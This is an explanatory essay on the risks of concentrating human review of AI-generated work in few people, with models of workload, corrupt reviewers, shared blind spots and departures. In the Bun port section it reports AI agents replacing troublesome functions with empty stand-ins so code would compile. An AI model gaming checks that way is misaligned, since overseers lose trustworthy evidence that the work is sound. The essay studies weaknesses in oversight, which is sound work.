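# Risks of concentrating review of AI output in very few human hands

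## How approval of AI work comes to rest on a few people

In human review of AI output, a person examines work an AI system has produced, before or after it takes effect, and can stop or reverse it. Organisations use it for computer code, insurance decisions, medical images and research. AI systems now produce this work faster than people can read it, and often only a few people decide whether to approve it. There are good reasons for this, since few people know a complex system well, but it also means that one tired, mistaken, dishonest or absent reviewer can affect a great deal of work.

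### From submission to decision

Software teams usually review changes as pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a body of code that its author submits for approval, and merging it makes the change part of the shared code. For example, an engineer whose company keeps its code on GitHub, a site for storing and jointly editing software, might ask GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, to fix a fault in the billing system. The agent writes the fix, opens a pull request and asks the engineer to review it. By default, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the automated tests do not run until a person presses a button, because the programs that run them may have access to passwords and other secrets.

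If the company requires approvals, a second person must approve the fix, because the engineer who asked for it cannot. The company can list "code owners" for each part of its code, and GitHub can then request their review automatically when a change touches that part. The second engineer opens the list of changed files, reads the altered lines and comments on anything doubtful, and Copilot revises the code in response. To approve the change, the reviewer clicks "Review changes", types a summary, selects "Approve" and submits, according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*. Someone then merges the change. Repository owners and administrators can also merge it without approval.

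Medical insurance has a comparable step. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs the public insurance programme Medicare, began a pilot called WISeR in six states. Private companies, which CMS invited to use AI, handle requests for prior authorization, meaning the insurer's agreement in advance to cover a treatment. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a doctor's office sends the company a request with the patient's records. The company checks that the patient, doctor and treatment fall within the pilot, then its software and clinical staff compare the records with Medicare's coverage rules. If the request meets the rules, the company issues a provisional approval that lasts 120 days. If it does not, the company can refuse it on those grounds only after a clinician has reviewed it. The doctor normally gets an answer within three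 days, can resubmit as often as necessary, and can ask to discuss the case with a clinician who has expertise in the condition.

A software company that requires approvals normally wants a person to give them, whereas CMS's WISeR model requires a person only for refusals. CMS wants "auto-approvals" wherever possible, according to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. Requiring a person for refusals protects patients from being refused by a machine, but a mistaken approval may pass without anyone having looked at it.

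### Examination and approval

Approval is the recorded decision that lets a piece of work go ahead. Rubber-stamping is giving that approval as a formality, without examining the work. It leaves much the same record as a careful review, but people inside organisations know the difference. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads. One said of colleagues in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs" (pull requests). These are impressions of other people's conduct and don't show how often rubber-stamping happens.

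The number of comments doesn't show how carefully a reviewer read the code either. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a finding that reviewers left no comment on 64.7% of pull requests in five large projects. Some of those approvals were probably rubber stamps, but other reviewers may have read the code carefully and found no problems.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, draws the same line for automated decisions in general. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) it contrasts oversight that improves decisions with oversight that is a "procedural formality". It takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues:

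- The system gives the person a means to intervene.
- The person has the information needed to judge the decision.
- The person has real authority to override it.
- The person's intentions fit the role.

Each condition can fail while approvals continue. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software matched tax data against welfare claims and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. In Poland, employment advisers had the authority to override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but they had too many cases and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Neither case involved a modern AI agent, but in both, the employer assigned people to check the software's output and then made checking difficult.

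### Three forms of concentration

People use "concentration" for several arrangements that need different remedies. One is having a single approver for each item. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) examined 25,264 pull requests that coding agents wrote for popular open-source projects between May and July 2025. In 78.9% of them, one person both reviewed the agent's work and added code to it. In another 9.8%, one person reviewed it and no human changed the code. In total, 88.7% involved only one human. GitHub's rule about a second person does not prevent this, because it applies only where a project requires approvals. Raida said in Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) that even small teams with more than 30 agent-written pull requests still mostly had one reviewer for each. The data cover three months early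 in the adoption of these tools and leave out private companies.

Concentration of review, in the narrower sense, is the degree to which a few people give most of the approvals in an organisation. A thousand pull requests with one approver each could have a thousand different approvers. A project that requires two approvals for every change can still have concentrated review if the same two people keep giving them. The problem is older than AI agents. Hajari, Malmir and colleagues (2023), in *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation*, studied more than 80,000 reviews in five large projects and found the workload highly concentrated.

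In the last and least visible form, a few people can set the rules by which software approves everything else. On September 1, 2026, GitHub began letting administrators count Copilot's approval toward the number a project requires, as it announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is off by default, and administrators who turn it on can choose which files Copilot may approve. An earlier setting, described in GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), lets them skip the human approval otherwise needed before the agent's tests run.

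This form of concentration can grow while the count of human approvals falls. Suppose ten reviewers approve 1,000 pull requests a month, 100 each. An administrator then lets software approve changes to documentation, tests and configuration files, which account for 700 of them. The ten reviewers now approve 30 each. Their work is still evenly divided, so a measure based on human approvals shows no concentration. But the administrator now decides how 700 changes a month are approved by choosing which file types to include, and if that choice is wrong, the same mistake recurs every month. The extreme case is a company whose software agents do everything. Newman and colleagues quote StrongDM's instruction to its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Under such a rule, nobody approves individual changes, and whoever writes the instructions has control.

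### Why AI pushes in this direction

The basic cause is that code is getting easier to produce while reviewers' attention stays scarce. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, describes this imbalance. Danjou (2026), in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, reports the same from Mergify, a company that sells merge automation, where output per engineer has roughly doubled since 2023. Danjou writes that on most teams only one or two senior engineers are trusted to review certain areas of the code, and that AI makes this worse by sending the same people more pull requests.

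That observation is plausible, but Danjou's figures cover output, not who approved it. It also conflates load with concentration. If the number of approvals doubles and two people still give 80% of them, their load doubles but their share stays the same. Their share rises only if something keeps new work from spreading to other reviewers, and several things do.

Approval comes to rest on a few people partly because few know the code well enough to judge changes to it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* lists a reviewer's familiarity with the code among the strongest predictors of how many defects the reviewer finds. Anyone can now produce a plausible change to an unfamiliar system, but the number of people able to judge it has not grown to match. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) found early signs of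 this in open-source projects owned by Microsoft. They compared projects in programming languages that Copilot's 2021 preview officially supported with projects in other languages. Less active contributors submitted more pull requests, while core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and their own code output fell by 19%. Xu and colleagues warn of a maintenance burden on "a shrinking pool of experts". The rise in reviewing is small, and the tool was far weaker than current agents, so I would rely on this study for the direction of the effect, not its size.

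Permissions limit the pool of reviewers more firmly. If a project counts only approvals from people with write access, no one else's approval counts, however many people are willing to review. Some projects have responded to the flood of pull requests by narrowing access further. The essay *The Final Bottleneck* describes Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers do not already trust. This protects the reviewers' time, but it also shuts out newcomers who might have become reviewers.

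AI also changes the author's role in review. Danjou describes running seven AI sessions in parallel, each producing its own pull request. One person directing seven agents knows each piece of code less well than seven human authors would, and those authors could also have reviewed one another's work. Newman and colleagues heard from reviewers whose coworkers could not explain their own changes, because the AI had made the choice and they had left it unchanged. Authors used to be the first to check their code, and when they stop doing so, the approver has to do all the checking.

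Authors also have some say over who reviews their work. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* notes that, without strict controls, they may keep choosing the same reviewers to avoid a rigorous check. This would concentrate approvals on the most lenient reviewers rather than the most expert. In *New trend*, an issue of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, Gergely relays accounts of developers who approve whenever the AI reviewer has no real comments, while colleagues who still read closely feel overloaded. These anecdotes suggest that a high share of approvals is not by itself a sign of expertise.

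Overload in turn makes automatic approval attractive. Danjou proposes merging routine updates automatically and saving close reading for changes that alter behaviour or are hard to undo. That may well be sensible, but it relieves the two senior engineers by moving part of the decision to whoever defines "routine".

### The risks of few reviewers

Fatigue is the most obvious danger. A reviewer with too much to read, or too few faults to find, starts to miss faults or to trust the machine. When there are few reviewers, a single bad one can also do more harm. That person may be an insider, who uses legitimate access to cause harm, or, less obviously, may have been captured, meaning that pressure, dependence or persuasion has bent their judgement towards another party's interest. In WISeR, such pressure can arise because the companies that employ the reviewing clinicians earn a share of the savings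 when Medicare does not pay. CMS audits these companies and withdraws the payment when a patient wins an appeal. Even so, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that within three months CMS had sent letters confronting four of the six contractors over backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials. The letters do not establish that money caused the denials.

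Shared blind spots are kinds of fault that several reviewers, human or AI, all tend to miss. A second approval adds little if the second reviewer overlooks the same things as the first. The last risk is dependence on individuals, who fall ill, change jobs or retire, taking knowledge that nobody else has.

### The case for few reviewers

The strongest reason to keep review in few hands is expertise. If reviewers find defects because they know the code, then sending changes to people who don't know it spreads approval more widely but makes the examination worse. Hajari and colleagues saw this when they replayed the history of five projects with different rules for choosing reviewers. Rules that favoured learners likely to stay reduced the risk from departures, but lowered reviewers' expertise by an amount the researchers call unacceptable. A mixed rule, which sent work to learners only when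 too few people knew the files, did better. Their results also expose a weakness in the argument from expertise, because people learn a system partly by reviewing it, and a project that always picks the current expert will continue to have few experts.

A small team that talks every day can also stay consistent more easily than a large one. CMS wants its contractors to apply the documentation requirements uniformly, so that two patients with the same records get the same answer. The benefit depends on the team being right, because a consistent error affects everyone. Written criteria can give a larger group some of the same consistency.

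Having few approvers also makes responsibility clearer. *The Final Bottleneck* is based on the view that machines cannot carry responsibility, so a person must understand and answer for what they ship. A sole named approver knows that the decision is theirs, whereas five approvers may each assume that another has read the difficult part. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues already saw authors behaving this way, pushing out what the agent had written and expecting others "to be the checks and balances".

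Finally, approval rights are a security risk. A person who can release an agent's test runs may expose passwords, and a person who can merge can put harmful code into a product. Each additional person with these rights gives attackers another account to steal. These risks are a good reason to restrict who can approve work, but a much weaker reason to restrict who reads it. GitHub already accepts reviews from people whose approval does not count toward merging, and displays them separately. A company can therefore ask many people to examine a change while letting only a few authorize the merge.

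## Models of workload, insiders, shared mistakes and departures

Five simple models, covering concentration itself, workload, insiders, shared mistakes and departures, show how these risks change as the amount of work grows or the number of reviewers shrinks. Their inputs are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, not figures from any organisation's records. The models are useful for comparing arrangements, but they are poor at predicting how many faults a real team will miss.

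### The effective number of reviewers

Suppose ten people approve changes at a company. Two of them give 40% of the approvals each, and the other eight give 2.5% each. The effective number of reviewers measures how concentrated the approvals are. It is one divided by the sum of the squares of each person's share. The two large shares contribute 0.16 each to the sum and the eight small ones 0.000625 each, which makes 0.325, and one divided by 0.325 is about 3.1. Approvals at this company are as concentrated as if about three people shared them evenly. If all ten people gave 10% each, the effective number would be ten.

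Economists use the same sum of squares, called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. Squaring gives most of the weight to the largest shares, so people who rarely approve anything hardly affect the result. If the company appoints ten more occasional reviewers, so that eighteen people split the remaining 20%, the headcount doubles but the effective number rises only from 3.08 to 3.10.

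The measure counts a corrected typo and a rewritten payment system as one approval each. It also depends on how much of the code is included. If ten people each have sole charge of a different part of the code, the effective number is ten for the whole company and one within each part. A company that wants to know where it depends on one person therefore has to calculate the number for each part separately. The measure also leaves out anyone who sets the rules for automatic approval.

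### More work for the same reviewers

Now take four reviewers who can each spend 120 minutes a day on review, or 480 minutes in total. If 40 items arrive each day, they have 12 minutes for each one. If AI agents raise the number to 160, they have 3 minutes. Assume that 5% of items are faulty and that a reviewer who spends t minutes on a faulty item finds the fault with probability

0.8 × (1 − e^(−t/10))

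where e is about 2.718. Under this formula each extra minute helps less than the one before, and even unlimited time finds only 80% of faults. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, assume a curve of the same shape in their model of AI-assisted work.

| | 40 items a day | 160 items a day |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per item | 12 | 3 |
| Faulty items | 2 | 8 |
| Chance of finding a fault | 56% | 21% |
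| Faults found | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Faults missed | 0.9 | 6.3 |

Volume rises fourfold but missed faults rise sevenfold, because there are more faults and the reviewers find a smaller share of them. The number of faults they find also rises, so a manager who tracks only that number would think review was improving. However much work arrives, these four people can't find more than about 1.9 faults a day, and almost every additional fault gets through. Naito (2026) makes the general point in *Flow-by-Flow* that institutions respond to the errors they see, while the errors they don't see grow with volume.

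These results depend heavily on the curve. In experiments, detection rates also depend on fatigue and on how rare faults are, and the curve includes neither. The curve also assumes that reviewers can start finding faults in the first minute. On that assumption, skimming all 160 items misses slightly fewer faults than the 6.9 missed by reading 40 properly and approving the other 120 unread. But if a reviewer needs five minutes to understand an item, three-minute reviews find nothing, and the team would do better to read fewer items with care.

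The model can also separate the effect of total workload from the effect of concentration. Suppose two of the four reviewers handle 80% of the items and the other two handle the rest. Missed faults rise from 0.9 to 1.0 a day at the low volume and from 6.3 to 6.4 at the high volume. Uneven sharing does some harm, but the total amount of work matters far more. If the two busy reviewers know the code better, their expertise could easily make up for the extra missed faults.

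The team could instead keep spending 12 minutes on each item and let work wait. It can then review 40 items a day. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from submission to decision is

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With 30 arrivals a day, an item takes a tenth of a working day. With 38 it takes half a day, with 39 a full day, and with 39.5 two days. At 40 or more the queue never settles, and at 160 it grows by 120 items a day. A team can therefore take on more work for a long time with little delay, then slow down sharply after a small further increase.

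This formula treats the four reviewers as one fast reviewer and assumes that work arrives at random and that review times vary in a particular way. Bartolucci and Vivo use a more general formula, in which waiting time also grows as the work becomes more variable. In their main example, an AI-assisted task takes 0.85 hours of human time on average, compared with an hour by hand. But 15% of AI-assisted tasks contain an error that the reviewer misses and that later needs a long repair. These repairs make tasks wait longer with AI than without it when arrivals are below about 76% of what the team could handle by hand. Above that level, the saving in average time matters more, and AI shortens the wait.

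These figures are assumptions, but the result matters for review because a tool can save time on the typical change and still make everyone wait longer.

Real teams usually mix the two responses, letting some work wait and checking some of it less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a sensible reviewer glances at a draft, estimates the risk that it contains an error, and examines it only if the risk exceeds a threshold. The threshold equals the value of the reviewer's time divided by the product of the reviewer's skill and the harm from an escaped error. A longer queue raises the threshold because the reviewer's time becomes more valuable when more items are waiting. In one worked example, the threshold rises from 11% to 33% when risky drafts become more common. The reviewer then stops examining drafts with a one-in-four chance of error, even though there are more of them. The reviewer in this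 model is not tired or lazy, so telling reviewers to be more careful would not solve the problem.

Hiring reviewers helps for a while, but Naito proves that work growing by a fixed percentage each year eventually overtakes capacity growing by a fixed amount. If work grows by 30% a year and capacity would otherwise stay level, doubling the capacity delays that point by 2.6 years. Slowing the growth of the work delays it much longer. Naito has in mind patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit and no mechanical test shows whether a submission is right. There is some evidence from patents that having less time harms review. In research Naito cites, examiners who got fewer hours per application after a promotion searched less and granted more patents, of lower average validity. A software company is in a better position than a patent office because it can run fewer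 agents and test much of what they write.

### The Bun port

A rewrite of Bun shows how much faster AI can produce code than people can read it. Bun runs and packages code written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, bought Bun in December 2025. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and that up to 64 copies of Claude, working at once under one engineer's supervision, finished the translation in 11 days. The merged change added 1,009,272 lines.

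Published guidance on code review recommends a much slower pace. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, which draws on 2,500 reviews at the technology company Cisco, advises reviewers to take no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time and to read fewer than 500 lines an hour. At 400 lines an hour, the original program would take about 1,340 hours to read, and the new code about 2,520 hours. An engineer who read around the clock for eleven days, or 264 hours, would have covered about a tenth of the new code. At eight hours a day, reading all of the new code would take 315 working days.

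The guidance dates from 2006 and is based on code that people wrote, so 400 lines an hour may be too slow for a mechanical translation. But the engineer would have had to read almost ten times as fast, day and night, to finish. Line-by-line human review was impossible, so the assurance had to come from something else.

That was mainly Bun's existing tests, which were written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run against the old and new versions. On one Linux system, there were 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the code only after all the tests passed on every supported platform, and confirmed that none had been skipped. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the altered code, without the author's reasoning, and had instructions to look for reasons it was wrong.

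Sumner read a lot of code, comparing old and new side by side, but mostly supervised the process. At one point the agents got code to compile by replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner added a rule telling the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the behaviour stopped within hours. This way of working is powerful because one new rule can correct thousands of changes. But if the supervising engineer misses a pattern, there may be nobody else to notice it.

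By July Sumner knew of 19 regressions (things that had worked before and no longer did), and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one Zig check contained a step the program needed. The matching Rust check is left out of the finished product, so the step was missing there, although the version developers use for debugging still worked. A person comparing the two files could easily have approved that line too.

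Nineteen known regressions is a small number for a million lines, and the new version also fixed 128 older bugs. However, Sumner works for the company that sells the model, and the count includes only problems that somebody has found. Bun was also an unusually good candidate because it had an original to compare against and an enormous set of tests that predated the AI's work. A new product has neither, and if agents write both the product and its tests, passing the tests is much weaker evidence that the product works.

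### Corrupt reviewers

A corrupt reviewer is willing to approve harmful work on purpose. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 1% chance of being corrupt, and every change needs one approval. If one person approves everything, there is a 1% chance that all the work is exposed to a corrupt reviewer. If ten people approve a tenth each, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one is corrupt, but each corrupt person exposes only a tenth of the work. The expected share of exposed work is 1% for any number of reviewers.

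The average exposure is the same with one reviewer or ten, but the size of the worst case changes. A corrupt sole reviewer exposes everything at once. With ten reviewers, the chance that two or more are corrupt is only 0.4%. A bank that could survive tampering in a tenth of its systems, but not in all of them, should therefore prefer ten.

This changes if attackers can choose who approves their work, as authors in many projects can. They then need at least one of the ten reviewers to be corrupt, and the chance of that is 9.6%, compared with 1% with a sole reviewer. With fifty reviewers, it would be almost 40%.

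Requiring two approvals has a different effect from adding reviewers. If the company assigns two people at random to each change, and each independently has a 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that both are corrupt is 0.01%.

| Arrangement | Chance of corrupt approval if the company assigns reviewers at random | Chance if the attacker chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer for everything | 1% | 1% |
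| Ten reviewers, one approval per change | 1% | 9.6% |
| Ten reviewers, two approvals per change | 0.01% | 0.43% |

Adding approvers limits how much damage each one can do, but gives an attacker more people to try. Requiring more approvals per change makes each attack harder. If a company worried about concentration lets forty more engineers approve changes alone, it makes some attacks easier. It could get more protection from its ten existing approvers by requiring two of them to approve each change and not letting authors choose their reviewers.

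Assigning reviewers at random protects against corrupt ones only if attackers can't keep resubmitting until they reach one. If one reviewer in ten is corrupt and each submission goes to a reviewer chosen at random, an attacker who submits ten times has a 65% chance of reaching a corrupt one. Sending a revised change back to the same reviewer prevents this.

The model's weakest assumption is independence. If one manager can put pressure on both reviewers, capturing both may be barely harder than capturing one, and the risk moves back up towards 1%. The 1% probably also varies from person to person. Someone who approves everything is a more valuable target for bribery or blackmail than someone who approves a tenth, which counts against sole reviewers, but a company can vet and monitor two people more thoroughly than fifty. The model covers only approval, and an administrator who can merge code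 without approval can get around all three arrangements.

### Mistakes that reviewers share

Two approvals also protect against honest mistakes, provided the two reviewers overlook different things. Suppose each misses 30% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 30% of 30%, or 9%. Correlation measures how far their misses coincide: it is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both always miss the same faults. For two reviewers with the same miss rate m and correlation r, the share of faults that both miss is

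m² + r × m × (1 − m)

With a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 19.5%, more than twice the figure for independent reviewers. With a correlation of 1, it is 30%, so the second reviewer adds nothing.

Two people who work separately and never discuss a change usually still don't make mistakes independently. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows why. It analyses a method for making critical software, such as flight controls, more reliable, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote on each output. For every possible input, Eckhardt and Lee considered the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on it. They proved that separately written versions fail independently only if that proportion is the same for practically every input. If some inputs are harder than others, versions fail together more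 often than they would if their failures were independent.

They explain this with two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another each has a 60% chance. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, so two independent coins would both land tails 25% of the time. The actual figure is 26%, the average of 0.4 × 0.4 and 0.6 × 0.6. Neither coin affects the other, but they land the same way slightly more often than independent coins would because they share conditions.

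The effect is larger when difficulty varies more. Suppose a quarter of faults are hard, and any reviewer misses 90% of them, while the rest are easy and any reviewer misses 10%. Each reviewer misses 30% overall, as before. Two reviewers both miss 81% of the hard faults and 1% of the easy ones, or 21% of all faults. That is slightly worse than the example with a correlation of 0.5, even though these reviewers have no shared training, contact or common bias. A third reviewer lowers the figure only to 18%, whereas it would be below 3% if their misses were independent. Most of the faults that get past two reviewers are hard ones, and another reviewer of the same kind will probably miss them too.

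Eckhardt and Lee found a similar gap in a hypothetical population of programs that each fail twice in 10,000 uses. If the programs failed independently, it would take five versions to bring failures below one in a billion by majority vote. With a plausible spread of difficulty across inputs, it took seventeen. They also showed that adding versions can make a majority vote less reliable if there are inputs that more than half of programmers get wrong. A panel of AI reviewers that decides by majority is open to this problem, while ordinary review avoids it when any single reviewer can block a change.

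Using different methods of checking can work better than adding people who use the same method. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extended the theory to teams that use different methods, and *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied it to finding faults in a single program. The data came from an experiment in which 27 students read two railway signalling programs and 36 others tested them, looking for eight faults planted in each program. One fault was missed by 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers, and another by 78% of the readers but only 19% of the testers.

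In the first program, an average reader missed 41% of the faults. Two readers together would miss 23.5%, compared with 17% if their misses were independent, a correlation of about 0.27. A reader and a tester would miss 19.9%. In the second program, a reader and a tester would miss 17.9%, which is less than if their misses were independent. Results from students looking for planted faults are a limited guide to professional review, but reading and testing differ because some faults are hard to see on the page and obvious when the program runs, and others are the reverse. This helps explain why Bun's tests were more useful than a third or fourth AI reviewer would have been. The AI reviewers were copies of one model and probably found the same things difficult.

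Correlation also affects whether a second reading is worth the time it takes. The four reviewers from the earlier example, with 40 items a day, can give each item one 12-minute reading, which misses 44% of faults, or two 6-minute readings by different people. If the two readers are independent, they miss 41%. At a correlation of 0.14 the advantage disappears, and at 0.27 they miss 47%. A team that adds a second approval without adding time may therefore find fewer faults, although it still gains protection against a corrupt reviewer.

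All this assumes that reviewers have the same average ability and don't influence each other. A reviewer who sees that a respected colleague has already approved a change may read it less carefully, which would raise the correlation. Researchers have measured how often the errors of people and AI systems coincide, and a company should replace the 0.5 with those measurements or, preferably, its own.

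### Departures

Key reviewers also leave. If 15% of staff leave each year, and departures are independent, the chance of losing at least one of two key reviewers within a year is 1 − 0.85 × 0.85, or about 28%. The chance of losing both is about 2%. Over three years, if the company trains nobody else, the chance of losing at least one rises to 62% and the chance of losing both to 15%.

Adding reviewers makes it more likely that someone will leave but makes each departure less serious. With ten reviewers, the chance of losing at least one in a year is 80%, but this would not be a crisis if the others could do the work. The harm depends on whether anyone who remains knows the same code. Suppose that, in the company where two reviewers each give 40% of approvals, one leaves and the other takes over all their work. The remaining reviewer now gives 80% of approvals, and the effective number of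 reviewers falls from 3.1 to about 1.6. That person's workload also doubles, so the reviews are likely to get worse.

The model treats departures as independent events, but colleagues often leave together, for a new company or in a round of layoffs. If the two key reviewers always left together, the chance of losing both in a year would be 15% rather than 2%. The model also treats all departures as equally harmful, but a person who retires after a year of training a successor does much less damage than one who leaves suddenly.

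Software researchers measure this kind of dependence with the bus factor, or truck factor: the smallest number of people whose departure would leave a project unable to continue. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, developed a way to estimate it from a project's history. Their program lists the source files, leaves out code from other projects, and combines accounts that belong to the same person. It then scores how well each developer is likely to know each file:

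3.293 + 1.098 × (1 if the developer created the file) + 0.164 × (the developer's changes) − 0.321 × ln(1 + other people's changes)

Creating a file adds about as much to a developer's score for that file as seven later changes. The developer with the highest score for a file counts as one of its authors, as does anyone whose score is close enough. The program then removes the developer who is an author of the most files, then the next, and so on until fewer than half the files have an author left. The number of people removed is the truck factor.

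Avelino and colleagues applied this to 133 popular projects on GitHub. The truck factor was one in 34% of them and two in another 31%, so about two-thirds of the projects depended on one or two people. The operating system Linux had the highest score, 57. The result can depend heavily on which files are counted. Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 when the researchers included the thousands of short installation recipes that users had contributed, and two when they excluded them.

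The researchers also asked the projects' developers whether the estimates were right. In 84% of usable answers, the developers agreed at least partly that the program had identified the main authors. Only 53% agreed at least partly that losing those people would put the project in trouble, and most of those who disagreed said that others could take over. PocketHub, an app, had become almost inactive after losing its single main author, who had been responsible for 78% of its files. Homebrew-cask had also lost its main author but was doing well, and a developer there credited thorough documentation and people ready to teach newcomers. A low truck factor is therefore a sign that a project may be fragile, but its survival depends partly on how well it has prepared.

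For review of AI output, the larger problem is that the estimate is based on who wrote the code. A senior engineer who reads every change but writes little would barely count, even though losing them might harm the project most. Conversely, an engineer who submits a file written by an AI agent gets full credit for creating it, whether or not they have read it. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) uses a variant of the method to study how AI-generated code affects such estimates. A company could run the same procedure on its approval records, removing the busiest approver of each part of the code until half the parts had no recent reviewer left. This would come closer to measuring the risk of concentrated review, but it would still treat approval without careful reading as evidence of knowledge.

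## Experiments on tired and over-trusting reviewers

A reviewer's chance of finding a fault depends on more than the time available for each item. In experiments, people detect less as a session goes on and when faults are rare, and they often accept a machine's wrong answer even when they could have worked out the right one. Someone reviewing long runs of mostly correct AI work faces all these conditions at once. Psychologists have studied watching and searching for decades, but experiments on programmers checking AI-written code are few and recent.

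### Long sessions

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. His 1948 clock test reproduced the problem in a laboratory. For two hours, people watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in small, equal steps, and had to respond when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* reports that their performance declined after about half an hour. Psychologists call this fall in detection over time the vigilance decrement.

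Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, reduced or removed the decline, as did telling people how well they were doing. Urging them to pay attention had no effect, according to *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the research by Klein and Feltmate (2025). In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes helped markedly.

Psychologists still disagree about what declines. People may become worse at telling signals from everything else, or they may need to be surer before they report one. Signal detection theory separates the two by counting false alarms as well as hits. It measures sensitivity as

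d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose a reviewer starts the day by objecting to 80% of faulty changes and 10% of sound ones, and ends it by objecting to 64% and 4%. At both times d′ is about 2.1. This reviewer can still tell good code from bad but has become more reluctant to object.

Klein and Feltmate describe results on both sides from as early as 1963. They also describe an argument by Thomson and colleagues that many modern tests can't distinguish growing caution from lost sensitivity, because people in them make almost no false alarms. Growing caution can then lower only the hits, which looks like lost sensitivity. People may also stop looking for a while, and a recent reanalysis of one large data set favoured such lapses over lost sensitivity. The remedy depends on the cause, since breaks should help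 a reviewer whose attention lapses, while one who has grown reluctant to object may need an easier way to raise a doubt.

Mackworth's half hour can't be taken as a safe limit for code review, because his pointer's jump was over in an instant, whereas a faulty line of code stays on the screen. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance tests and medical screening, where an image stays in view until the reader moves on. A reviewer whose mind wanders for ten seconds can reread the line if they notice the lapse.

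### Rare faults

In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people look for target objects in simulated airport baggage screening, with images that stayed in view. When half of the images contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets. When 1% did, they missed 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This tendency to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rarer is called the low-prevalence effect.

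At the miss rates Wolfe and colleagues found, reviewers would miss 35 faults if 1,000 items contained 500, and 3 if they contained 10. Better AI would therefore let fewer faults through in total, although reviewers would catch a smaller share of them. A company that tested its reviewers on a batch full of faults would overestimate how well they catch the occasional one in ordinary work.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that later researchers found the effect in trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers looking for hazards. One cause seems to be that people get used to answering "nothing there" and do so too quickly. Another is inattention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches by 60 members of the public when targets appeared in 10% and in 50% of images. They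 attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

People's tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one change raised detection of rare targets. It added short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also raised false alarms. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewarding some targets more than others also improved detection of rare ones, but when reward and frequency favored different targets, frequency had the stronger effect.

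### Wrong advice from a machine

A tired reviewer fails to notice a fault, whereas a reviewer with automation bias accepts a machine's output even though other available evidence shows that it is wrong. The best-known recent experiment on automation bias is by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews it along with other medical studies. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

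| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong. The drop in accuracy is measured against cases with correct suggestions, so it reflects both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. The AI was also fictitious, and nobody's treatment depended on the ratings.

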